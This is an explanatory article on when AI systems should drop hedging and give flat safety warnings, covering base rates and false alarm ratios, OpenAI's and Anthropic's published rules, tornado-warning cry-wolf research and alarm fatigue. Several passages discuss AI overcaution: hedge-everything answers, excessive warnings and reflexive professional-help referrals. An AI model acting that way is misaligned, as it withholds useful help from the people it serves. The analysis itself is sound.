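# When an AI System Should Stop Hedging and Issue a Flat Warning

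## What a flat warning is and what developers tell AI systems to say

A warning is a message that reaches people while they can still act to avoid a danger or reduce its harm. Weather services, hospitals and computer-security teams have issued warnings for decades, and each has had to decide how sure it must be before it tells people to act. Waiting for certainty means warning some people too late, but warnings based on thin evidence are usually wrong, and people who have heard many false warnings may stop listening.

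Developers of AI systems now face the same decision. People ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude about chest pains, strange emails and the smell of gas. Hospitals and companies also run monitoring systems, which continuously scan data or conversations and raise alerts without being asked. The evidence is usually incomplete, and someone has to decide in advance how the software should respond to it.

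Chatbots often hedge when in doubt, using wording such as "it might be" or "I am not sure" to lower the stated confidence of a claim. Hedging is often honest, but a person with a real emergency can read a carefully hedged answer and fail to act. A flat warning states a danger without qualification and tells the person what to do now. Escalation means moving from information or hedged advice to a flat warning, or to alerting another person.

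### One danger in three wordings

Suppose someone tells an assistant that they and their partner have had headaches and nausea since they turned on the gas heater, and that they both feel better outdoors. Carbon monoxide, an odorless gas that can kill, would explain this. So would a virus, if the timing and the relief outdoors were coincidences. Suppose the assistant estimates a 30% chance of a leak (an invented figure).

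An AI system could give the odds: "There is about a 30% chance that your heater is leaking carbon monoxide." This is precise, but the reader has to know that carbon monoxide kills people in their sleep, judge that 30% is far too high a risk to accept, and conclude that they should leave the house. A heating engineer could do that quickly, but someone else might notice only that there probably isn't a leak.

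Or it could hedge: "Headaches and nausea have many causes, including viral infections. Carbon monoxide is one possibility, so you may want to have the heater checked." This is all true, but it leaves out the number and sets no deadline, so many people would take it to mean a phone call some time this week. Advice like this can amount to false reassurance, which is telling someone or implying that there is no danger when there is.

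The flat warning would be: "Carbon monoxide is leaking into your home. Get everyone outside now and call the emergency services from there." The reader only has to decide whether to obey, but doesn't learn how likely a leak is, since the same words would fit a 30% or a 95% chance. This is also an honesty problem, because at 30% the first sentence will be false seven times in ten. The instruction may well be right every time, since a person can be right to leave the house even when there probably isn't a leak.

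### Answering a question and interrupting someone

The carbon monoxide case began with a question, which helps the assistant. The person has stopped to describe a problem, so they will probably read the reply. The assistant can ask for more information, such as whether the house has a carbon monoxide alarm, before it commits to an answer. People who write in about headaches near a heater are also more likely to have a leak than people picked at random. The drawback is that the assistant has to reply, and a reply without a warning can suggest that there is no danger.

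A monitoring system normally stays silent because nearly everything it checks, such as heart rhythms on a hospital ward or logins on a company network, is harmless. Each alert pulls someone away from other work. A false alarm annoys that person immediately, but nobody notices a missed danger at the time. The alert may also go to a third party, such as a nurse, a security analyst or the police, who knows less about the situation than the person in it.

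ChatGPT answers its users, and OpenAI separately investigates some conversations for signs of serious real-world harm. OpenAI writes in *Our commitment to community safety* that it assesses these cases against structured criteria and notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user has not asked for this notification and may be the source of the danger rather than its victim, so a threshold that suits ChatGPT's replies may not suit notifying the police.

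### Counting right and wrong warnings

Counting cases makes it easier to compare warning policies. In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 cases are real emergencies. The system can run at a loose setting, where it warns on slight evidence, or a strict one, where it needs more. Later sections use the same 10,000 cases.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that draw a warning (hits) | 95 | 80 |
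| Emergencies that draw no warning (misses) | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless cases that draw a warning (false alarms) | 990 | 198 |
| Harmless cases that draw no warning | 8,910 | 9,702 |
| All warnings | 1,085 | 278 |
| Precision | 8.8% | 28.8% |
| False alarm ratio | 91.2% | 71.2% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% |

A hit is an emergency that got a warning, and a miss is one that didn't. A false alarm is a warning given when there was no danger. Precision is the share of warnings that are right, which at the loose setting is 95 out of 1,085, or 8.8%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms, or one minus the precision.

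The false alarm rate, which is easily confused with the false alarm ratio, is the share of harmless cases that draw a warning. At the strict setting that is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 2% for a system whose warnings are wrong 71% of the time. Someone who has just received a warning needs the false alarm ratio, because it measures how often such warnings are wrong. The false alarm rate is useful to people with nothing wrong who want to know how often the system will bother them.

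The gap between the two comes from the base rate, which is how common the danger is among all the cases the system sees. Here it is 1%. With 99 harmless cases for every emergency, even a small share of the harmless ones swamps the hits. The general formula is:

precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

where the hit rate is the share of emergencies that draw a warning (95% at the loose setting). Suppose the same system, with the same hit rate and false alarm rate, went to work somewhere with 1,000 emergencies in 10,000 cases. It would produce 950 hits and 900 false alarms, and its precision would rise from 8.8% to 51%. With only 10 emergencies in 10,000 cases, precision would fall to about 1%. The software would be no better or worse in either place. This is one reason to distrust a precision figure that a developer measured on a test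 set packed with emergencies, and it is also why an assistant answering worried people can often afford to be blunter than a monitor that watches everybody.

The two settings differ in their warning threshold, the probability of danger above which the system issues a flat warning. Raising it from loose to strict removes 792 false alarms and adds 15 misses. If the strict setting's warnings are all among the loose setting's warnings, as they would be if only the threshold changed, then the loose setting issues 807 extra warnings, of which only 15, or fewer than 2%, concern a real emergency. The loose setting's overall precision of 8.8% doesn't show this because it averages the doubtful cases with the obvious ones.

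A system can also be wrong when it gives no warning. At the strict setting, 20 of the 9,722 cases that get no warning are emergencies, or about one in 490. At the loose setting, it is about one in 1,800. So someone who gets no warning is probably safe at either setting, but more likely to be safe at the loose one.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, whose current edition dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models are taking more consequential actions, and so need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI built the new edition on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's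 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

That duty is general, but the 2025 Spec was more specific about wording. OpenAI (2025) wanted the assistant to state its uncertainty more explicitly when the stakes are high, and to use ordinary words rather than percentages. It ranked a confident right answer best, a hedged right answer below it, and a confident wrong answer worst of all. So OpenAI treated hedging as a drawback worth accepting when the answer might be wrong.

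An instruction to be more explicit about uncertainty when stakes are high works well when the danger lies in the answer itself. A wrong medication dose, for example, was among the errors that OpenAI hoped to reduce by expressing uncertainty. If the model is unsure of the dose, it should hedge more as the stakes rise. In the carbon monoxide case, the danger is already in the house, so higher stakes are a reason to be plainer. Applying the instruction there without thought produces the hedged answer about viral infections.

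OpenAI had a separate rule for the second kind of case. The February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in his blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included a rule headed "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm". Under it, the assistant should give anyone in imminent danger whatever safety-critical information it has, such as an emergency number. The rule on expressing uncertainty was a "guideline", the weakest of the Spec's five levels of authority, which context alone can override. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. By the same logic, a user who wants short, definite answers could switch off much of the hedging without mentioning hedging at all.

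Some of this may no longer hold after the October 2026 revision. OpenAI's release note, in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions changes to some behavioral defaults and the retirement of most detailed style guidance. It doesn't list the rules on uncertainty or imminent harm among the changes. The preference for words over percentages could have been removed with the style guidance, so it is safer to treat it as OpenAI's 2025 position than as a current instruction. There is stronger evidence that the commitment on emergencies still holds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts, judged them similar in philosophy and practice, and found the "red-line principles" unchanged, including the principle that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

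In the 2025 text, OpenAI bound itself to that principle only in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. It encouraged outside developers to follow the principle but did not require them to. A company that builds a symptom checker on an OpenAI model would have to write its own commitment to give buyers the same assurance.

In the new edition, OpenAI also wants the model to point out consequences the user has overlooked, and then leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz reads this as a duty to warn people who are making a mistake, and then let them make it. A flat warning can meet that standard, because the user is still free to ignore it. OpenAI's example, though, is a user about to send an angry email, who could sleep on it. Helping someone reflect would be the wrong response if their house were filling with gas, because they would have no time for it.

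According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company also introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. When "credible risks" arise, the model should put prevention and early intervention first and encourage the teenager to involve parents, other trusted adults or professionals. The model should therefore escalate earlier than it might for an adult, but how much earlier depends on what counts as credible. In March 2026, according to the same notes, OpenAI announced that an update to one of its models would reduce two opposite faults, unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", which suggests that the balance is hard to strike.

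### Anthropic's rules

*Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec. Amanda Askell is its main author, and Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of it. It is addressed mainly to Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It covers the company's general-access models but only partly covers some specialized ones.

Claude should always refer people to emergency services or give them basic safety information when a life is at risk. But Askell and Carlsmith count excessive warnings as a fault, and they forbid Claude to create false urgency. The rule against false urgency is most naturally read as a rule about manipulation. On that reading, a good-faith warning that proves mistaken would not break it, but a warning that exaggerates the danger so that people will obey would. This matters for the carbon monoxide example, because "carbon monoxide is leaking into your home" overstates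 what the assistant knows.

Askell and Carlsmith object to needless caution throughout the document. They reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and write that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. Their model is a friend with a doctor's knowledge, who speaks frankly about a person's specific situation, without a professional's fear of liability, and who knows when to send them to someone else. Such a friend would hedge less than most chatbots do. They would also tell people to go to the hospital less often than a liability lawyer might like, and would be more serious when they did.

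Anthropic's reasons for mostly avoiding fixed rules also bear on whether a flat warning should have a fixed trigger. Askell and Carlsmith prefer judgment because rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. They also worry about what a model learns from a rule. They suggest that training a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't serve the person, might teach it more generally to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A crude rule such as "send every chest pain to the emergency room" could plausibly have the same effect.

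But Anthropic also lists the conditions under which clear rules make the most sense: when errors are severe enough for predictability to become critical, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Emergency warnings easily meet the first condition and may well meet the second, since a model that has been agreeing with a user for an hour is badly placed to suddenly tell them they are in danger. Anthropic's own reasoning therefore makes a decent case for a fixed threshold for these warnings, which the constitution's firm rule on emergency referral partly provides.

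### The number the rules leave out

Neither company gives a probability at which caution should become an instruction. The triggers are words such as "imminent", "credible" and "at risk", and reasonable people would put very different numbers on them. A 1% chance of death is literally a risk to life, and few people would ordinarily accept it. But if a 1% chance of an emergency were enough, then with a base rate of 1% Claude would have to send all 10,000 people in the table for help before learning anything more about them. That would break the rule against excessive warnings. The threshold therefore has to be above 1%, and the constitution leaves Claude to judge how far above.

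OpenAI's 2025 ranking of answers doesn't supply the number either, because it orders the outcomes without indicating how far apart they are. Suppose a confident right answer scores 10 points, a hedged right answer 8, a hedged wrong answer −5 and a confident wrong answer −20. If p is the probability of being right, confidence has the higher expected score when 10p − 20(1 − p) is greater than 8p − 5(1 − p), which happens when p is above about 88%. If a confident wrong answer scores −8 instead, the cutoff drops to 60%. Both sets of scores fit OpenAI's ranking, but a model with a 75% chance of being right should hedge under the first and be confident under the second.

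A deeper problem with using the ranking as a guide to warnings is that it scores whether the answer was true. By that standard, the flat warning about carbon monoxide is a confident wrong answer, the worst result, in seven cases out of ten, even though it would save the people in the other three. An assistant that strictly applied the ranking would use its plainest language only for dangers it was nearly certain of.

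Worked examples could fill some of the gap, since a model can learn where a line falls from cases on either side of it, but the new Spec's examples seem weak. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new ones every consideration points to the same answer, so neither the model nor the reader can learn from them what to do in a difficult case. For warnings, the difficult cases are the ones that separate the loose setting from the strict one. In those cases, a plain instruction would be wrong more than 98 times in 100 but would still reach 15 people in real danger.

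A developer could use either setting and fairly claim to follow the current written rules. Choosing between them requires knowing how much harm each kind of error does and how many people heed warnings, which the table doesn't show. The rules also don't fully determine how chatbots behave in practice. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude and its constitution.

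## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

In the invented example of 10,000 cases, the loose setting warns 95 of the 100 people in real danger, and the strict setting warns 80. But a warning protects people only if they comply with it, and the loose setting's 792 extra false alarms could make them less likely to do so. If compliance fell by more than about a sixth, fewer people in danger would act on a warning under the loose setting than under the strict one.

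The cry-wolf effect is a fall in trust or compliance after earlier false alarms. Researchers have had trouble confirming it outside the laboratory. Most of the field evidence concerns tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms, close to the strict setting's 71%. The National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, counts one as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning lasts. It doesn't tell the public afterwards which warnings were false, so people have to judge from what they see and hear.

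### Deaths where false alarms are common

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in casualty records from U.S. tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly the difference between an average area and one with a higher ratio than five-sixths of the others, was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, it was the local, recent ratio that mattered.

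Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

This is serious evidence because it concerns deaths rather than opinions, but Simmons and Sutter didn't observe anyone ignoring a warning. Areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that nobody measured, and statistical adjustment can't remove those differences. In a later analysis of tornadoes from the same years, Sutter and Simmons (2010), in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, found that tornadoes with 16 to 20 minutes' warning killed 57% more people than similar tornadoes with no advance warning. The extra notice is unlikely to have killed them, so those storms were probably more dangerous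 in some way that the data didn't capture. A few disasters can also change the estimates substantially, because only 347 of almost 21,000 tornadoes killed anyone, and 41 accounted for half of all the deaths.

### What people did when a warning came

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to observing behavior. They picked 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, most of them real tornadoes, and telephoned households in the affected counties within about a month. In 804 interviews, they asked what people had done at the time, then compared the answers with each county's official false alarm ratio, averaged over three years.

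People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. Each extra percentage point lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 2%, so ten extra points would lower them by about 18%. (The odds are the chance that someone acts divided by the chance that they don't.) The effect on sheltering was stronger, with ten extra points lowering the odds of sheltering, as opposed to doing nothing, by about 39%. Having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting as much as an extra 38 points on the false alarm ratio would.

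People didn't seem to know how often their warnings were false. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. After Trainor and colleagues adjusted for trust and other factors, the official ratio didn't predict people's ratings, and the ratings didn't predict whether people acted.

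The ratio may affect what people do, even though they misjudge it badly, because they learn from experience without keeping count. Someone who has gone down to the basement five times for nothing may move more slowly the sixth time and still tell an interviewer that false alarms are rare. Something else about those counties may instead explain the difference. Everyone interviewed about the same event shared a county ratio, so the 804 interviews contain at most 17 different values, and one or two unusual counties could account for much of the pattern. The response rate was only 11%, and the interviewers called only landlines, so 31% of the sample was over 65. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

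In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) proposed that warning errors could affect behavior by reducing trust. In a large regional survey, people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say that they would protect themselves in a hypothetical warning. When the researchers compared the answers with official records, they found that people's impressions of accuracy partly reflected the errors they had experienced. An earlier conference paper with the same title (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2013) described a survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, about five times Trainor's sample, which may be why a weak link between real and perceived errors showed up more clearly. Missed tornadoes also lowered trust, so a forecaster who issued fewer warnings to protect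 the agency's credibility could damage it by missing more tornadoes.

Ripberger and colleagues have good evidence that errors reduce trust, but they didn't measure how much that loss of trust stops people from taking shelter. They asked people whether they would take shelter, and saying yes is easier than doing it at two in the morning with three children.

The largest of these studies, however, found that the real false alarm ratio in people's counties didn't predict whether they reported having acted on a past warning by, for example, going to a safe place or collecting supplies. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States online in the summer of 2016 and matched them to five years of county records. People again underestimated the false alarm ratio, putting it at 39% on average when the average for their counties was about 87%.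 The ratio they perceived had essentially no correlation with the real one.

Lim and colleagues' surveys were large enough for their null result to be informative. Their margins of error imply that a ten-point rise in the actual false alarm ratio could have lowered the odds of acting by at most about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other. Trainor's estimate of 18% is well outside both limits, though it has a wide margin of its own. One difference between the studies is that Lim's respondents lived with extremely high ratios. For about 30% of them, every tornado warning in their county over five years had been false. The surveys are good evidence that going from 80% to 90% makes little difference in that region, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the ratio fell to 40%.

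Lim and colleagues also found that people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. This may be because people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions. It is also hard to know what the question about false alarms measured, because people who thought false alarms were common should have rated warnings as less accurate, but the two answers were almost unrelated.

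Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are unsure whether to issue a tornado warning to issue it. That is reasonable for a danger that can kill within minutes, but their data don't show that false alarms are harmless. After a false alarm, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act, and 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. Many people must have agreed with more than one of these statements. If a tornado is ten minutes away, looking for more information could use up most of the time available.

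### Experiments with controlled false alarms

In a laboratory, researchers can control how many false alarms people get, so they don't have to worry about differences between counties. In early work of this kind for his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful electric shocks and then canceled the shocks. According to the science magazine Nautilus, each false alarm made the warnings less credible. But Breznitz's volunteers only had to wait for the shock, while most people who receive a warning have to decide whether a precaution is worth the trouble.

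In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had psychology students play the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 winter nights, they saw a forecast of the low temperature and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted brought a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was therefore worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%, the cost of salting divided by the penalty it would prevent. Students who did well won a few real dollars.

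Most students also had a computerized aid that advised them whether to salt. LeClerc and Joslyn set its threshold for recommending salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing. Some students saw only the advice and the temperature forecast, and others also saw the probability of freezing. A control group had no aid. The full results, for 354 students, are in LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, on which the article is based.

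| | 10% threshold | 20% threshold | 30% threshold | 40% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nights with a recommendation to salt | 56 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| False alarms | 38 | 29 | 18 | 8 |
| False alarm ratio | 68% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Compliance score, advice only | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Compliance score, advice and probability | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
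| Expected cost per night, advice only | $1,084 | $1,050 | $1,033 | $1,042 |
| Expected cost per night, advice and probability | $1,028 | $991 | $994 | $997 |

The compliance score compares how often students' choices matched the advice with how often the choices of students without an aid would have matched it. A score of 1.00 means the aid had no influence. The expected cost of a night is $1,000 if the student salted and $5,000 times the chance of freezing if they didn't, so it measures the quality of the decision regardless of the actual weather.

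Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% added nine false alarms, and the average compliance score, across students who were and weren't given the probability, fell from 1.16 to 1.05. LeClerc and Joslyn described this as the first evidence they knew of for a significant cry-wolf effect on weather decisions in a controlled experiment. According to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), they called the effect moderate and said false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

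But it isn't clear that the false alarms themselves caused the drop. The false alarm ratio rose by only four points, from 64% to 68%. Few people would notice that over 60 nights, but they would be much more likely to notice that the aid recommended salting on 56 of them. Advice that is almost always the same carries little information. The advice was also worse, because salting on a night with a 15% chance of freezing costs more than it saves. Students who ignored the aid on such a night made the right decision, so some of what looks like lost trust may have been good judgment. Either way, the aid had become useless to students who saw only its advice, because their expected cost of $1,084 a night was the same as the control group's.

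Reducing false alarms didn't help much either. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 of the 29 false alarms but made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions among students who saw only the advice. At 40%, the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students stopped following its advice. Yet, averaged over both formats, they rated their trust slightly higher at this threshold than at any other, so a developer who measured only trust would have chosen the aid that students followed least.

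Showing the probability worked better. At the 20% threshold, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. Perfect obedience at that threshold would have cost $920, so showing the probability closed almost half the gap. It also seemed to raise trust, although that difference was not quite statistically significant. One plausible reason is that a false alarm no longer looks like a mistake. If the advice is to salt because there is a 25% chance of freezing, the student should expect a mild night three times out of four.

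Showing people a probability did not always help. In LeClerc's earlier experiments with a similar task, students who saw a chance of freezing between about 17% and 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, although salting was the better choice at those odds. Seeing such a low probability can lead people to skip a precaution they should take. This is a problem for warnings about rare disasters, because the probability that justifies acting may be much lower than 20%.

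### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

The 40% threshold did so badly because people both act when a warning system sounds and relax when it is silent. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use automated warnings, named the first compliance and the second reliance. Students comply with the aid when they salt because it recommends salting, and they rely on it when they save the $1,000 because it recommends not salting.

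In principle, false alarms lower compliance, because people learn that an alarm may mean nothing, and misses lower reliance, because people learn that silence may not mean safety. LeClerc's compliance score combines the two, because it counts agreement with both advice to salt and advice not to salt. At the 10% threshold, the aid recommended salting almost every night, so a low score mostly means that students ignored its alarms. At the 40% threshold, it recommended against salting on 45 of 60 nights, so a low score mostly means that students salted anyway.

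Katharina Hembach-Stunden and two colleagues found the same split in an online experiment published in 2023. Nautilus reports that participants received forecasts for ten seasons, each of which could be normal or extreme, and could spend points on protection. The task was more like a farmer preparing for a drought than a family deciding whether to evacuate. People whose forecasts produced many false alarms spent less on protection than people with accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they no longer trusted forecasts of a normal season.

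People who rely less on a warning system and protect themselves all the time are safer, but they have to take precautions even when there is no danger, and they gain little from having the system. A nurse who doesn't trust a heart monitor to sound an alarm when something is wrong has to keep checking the patient, which is the work the monitor was supposed to save.

Research on people who operate machines shows that compliance with a system's alerts and reliance on its silence are not fully separate. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens had volunteers fly a simulated drone and search for targets while an automated system monitored for faults. In their 2006 paper, false alarms mainly affected how people responded to alerts, and misses mainly affected how much attention they could spare for other tasks. But in a 2007 experiment with Jason McCarley, they found that false alarms reduced both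 compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. This makes sense, because a person who has seen a system raise alarms for no reason may doubt its competence in general and so trust its silence less.

The cry-wolf effect was harder to find among professionals at work. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts that warned US air-traffic controllers of possible collisions, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored real ones or responded to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The controllers could see the same aircraft on their own screens, so they could tell a false alert from a real one without trusting the system. Most people who receive a tornado warning, or a chatbot's warning about their chest pain, have no independent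 way to check it.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, Trainor asked about an event a few weeks earlier, Ripberger asked what people would do in a hypothetical event, and LeClerc watched students spend play money. These measures need not change together. In LeClerc's study, the same students trusted the 40% aid most and followed it least.

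It also matters whether a study uses the real false alarm ratio or the one people perceive. Lim and colleagues found that people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act, but they cite a 2017 study of Nebraska undergraduates by Jauernic and Van Den Broeke that found the reverse. Perceptions are hard to interpret because they may result from trust as well as affect it. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, whatever the official ratio was. Someone who likes a forecaster may be more forgiving about what counts as a mistake.

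People also mean different things by a false alarm. When Trainor's interviewers asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued, because someone was mistaken, careless or even lying. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. The official ratio doesn't distinguish between these. If people forgive a warning that was reasonable, false alarms could do a lot of damage in one town and very little in another with the same ratio.

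Another difference is how familiar the alarm is. People in the southeastern United States hear tornado warnings regularly and have routines for them. Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, had a siren to warn residents if the dam upstream failed. In July 2020, the siren went off by accident and a recorded message told everyone to evacuate. Many did, and thought they might die. It was the first of eight false alarms in four years. One resident told Nautilus that if the siren sounded again, she would panic but wait to find out whether it was real. The mayor said he drove to the evacuation site each time and nobody joined him. This is only one town, but the siren meant people had to abandon their homes, and faulty equipment caused the false alarms. Both are good reasons to expect a stronger effect than from tornado warnings.

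Researchers can also mistake other problems for a cry-wolf effect. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on one day in January 2017. The local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, which could easily have made people complacent. Yet the survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to respond, though many had no safe place to go. Eleven of the dead were in two manufactured-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. The study could include only survivors, and people who ignored the warnings may have been more likely to die. Still, researchers will overestimate the cry-wolf effect if they blame false alarms for every failure to take shelter.

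The studies suggest that false alarms probably lower compliance moderately, but the effect depends heavily on the circumstances. It seems stronger when a system warns almost all the time or when its mistakes look careless. People tolerate a surprising number of false alarms when the danger is deadly and the precaution takes little effort. None of the studies suggests that one or two false alarms make most people ignore later warnings, and there is little evidence that lowering the false alarm ratio by a few percentage points would restore much compliance.

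### What carries over to AI systems

The road-salting experiment is the closest match to an AI adviser. An automated system repeatedly advised each person on their own decision, and they quickly found out whether it was right. Many monitoring systems work like this. A security analyst who investigates an alert usually learns within hours whether there was an attack, and may see dozens more alerts that week. (The number of alerts is a problem even when they are right.) Developers of monitoring systems should therefore take the laboratory results seriously, including the finding that too strict a threshold can also destroy compliance.

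Most chatbot users, by contrast, will rarely get an emergency warning, so they have little chance to learn that such warnings are usually false. They may also never find out whether a particular warning was correct. Someone who leaves the house because of a possible gas leak will learn from the fire department whether there was one, but someone who deletes a suspicious email may never know whether it was a scam. If users never learn whether a warning was correct, its accuracy can't affect how much they trust later ones.

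On the other hand, people judge the Weather Service on its forecasts and warnings, while a chatbot's users see it make mistakes about many other things. A person who has caught a chatbot inventing a book title may doubt it when it tells them to call an ambulance. Ripberger's finding that trust in the source affects people's response makes this plausible, but a tornado survey can't show how strong the effect would be for chatbots.

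Chatbots also have an advantage over sirens because they can give their reasons. LeClerc cites earlier research in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognize the cause. Trainor's respondents similarly distinguished reasonable warnings from unjustified ones. A chatbot could say that headaches that go away outdoors are a classic sign of carbon monoxide poisoning, and that leaving the house is the only safe way to find out. If the heater turns out to be fine, the user can see that the advice was still sensible.

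Trainor's estimate shows how much the cry-wolf effect could matter, though none of these studies gives a number that a developer could safely copy. The false alarm ratio is 20 points higher at the loose setting than at the strict one. If each point lowered the odds of acting by 2%, and 80% of people obeyed warnings at the strict setting, then about 73% would obey at the loose setting. Despite that drop of about a tenth, the loose setting would still protect more people. If only 50% obeyed at the strict setting, about 40% would obey at the loose one, and that drop of a fifth would make the strict setting slightly better. The same cry-wolf effect could therefore justify different thresholds for two systems, depending on how many people obeyed their warnings to begin with.

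## Warning fatigue from too many alerts

Too many warnings can make people pay less attention to them, even when every warning is accurate. This is called warning fatigue. One cause is habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal. People who move next to a railway line, for example, hear every train for the first week and hardly any after a few months. Another cause is overload, when alerts arrive faster than anyone can deal with them.

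The cry-wolf effect comes from errors, so a developer can reduce it by making fewer errors or explaining them better. Neither will do much for people who have habituated to the warnings, because they may think the system is excellent and still not notice what it displays. The two problems usually occur together, since systems that warn often also tend to be wrong often. A developer can therefore easily treat one problem while the other causes most of the harm.

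### Telling habituation from distrust

Most software can record when a warning appeared, how long it stayed on the screen and whether the person opened the details. People read about four words a second, so anyone who closes a 40-word warning after one second hasn't read it. If most dismissals are that quick, and viewing times shrank as people saw more warnings, the likely cause is habituation, which grows with repetition. People who distrust the warnings will, at least at first, take long enough to read them, perhaps check another source, and then dismiss them anyway. They should also dismiss more warnings after the system has made an obvious mistake.

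These signs can mislead. A pharmacist who has seen the same alert 200 times may recognize it in half a second and dismiss it for a good reason. Someone who has read 30 useless warnings may come to distrust them and stop reading, which looks like habituation in the log. A long viewing time may only mean that the person stepped away from the screen.

Two small experiments can help a developer tell whether users ignore warnings out of habituation or distrust. The developer can change the look of the warning for some users without changing its content or accuracy. If those users start reading the warnings again, the problem was probably habituation, because a new look gives nobody a reason to trust the system more. The developer can also plant a test warning about something plainly dangerous, in a setting where ignoring it does no harm. Only someone who still reads the warnings, even if they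 distrust the system, has a chance of noticing it.

### Hospital alarms and drug alerts

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 31 days in five intensive care units with a total of 77 beds. They counted more than 2.5 million. Most were silent messages on a screen, but there were still 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. A nurse who responds slowly under these conditions may have grown used to the alarms, may distrust the monitor, or may be busy with another patient's alarm.

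Prescribing software interrupts doctors with alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate orders. Doctors can override these alerts with a click. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found override rates between 49% and 96%.

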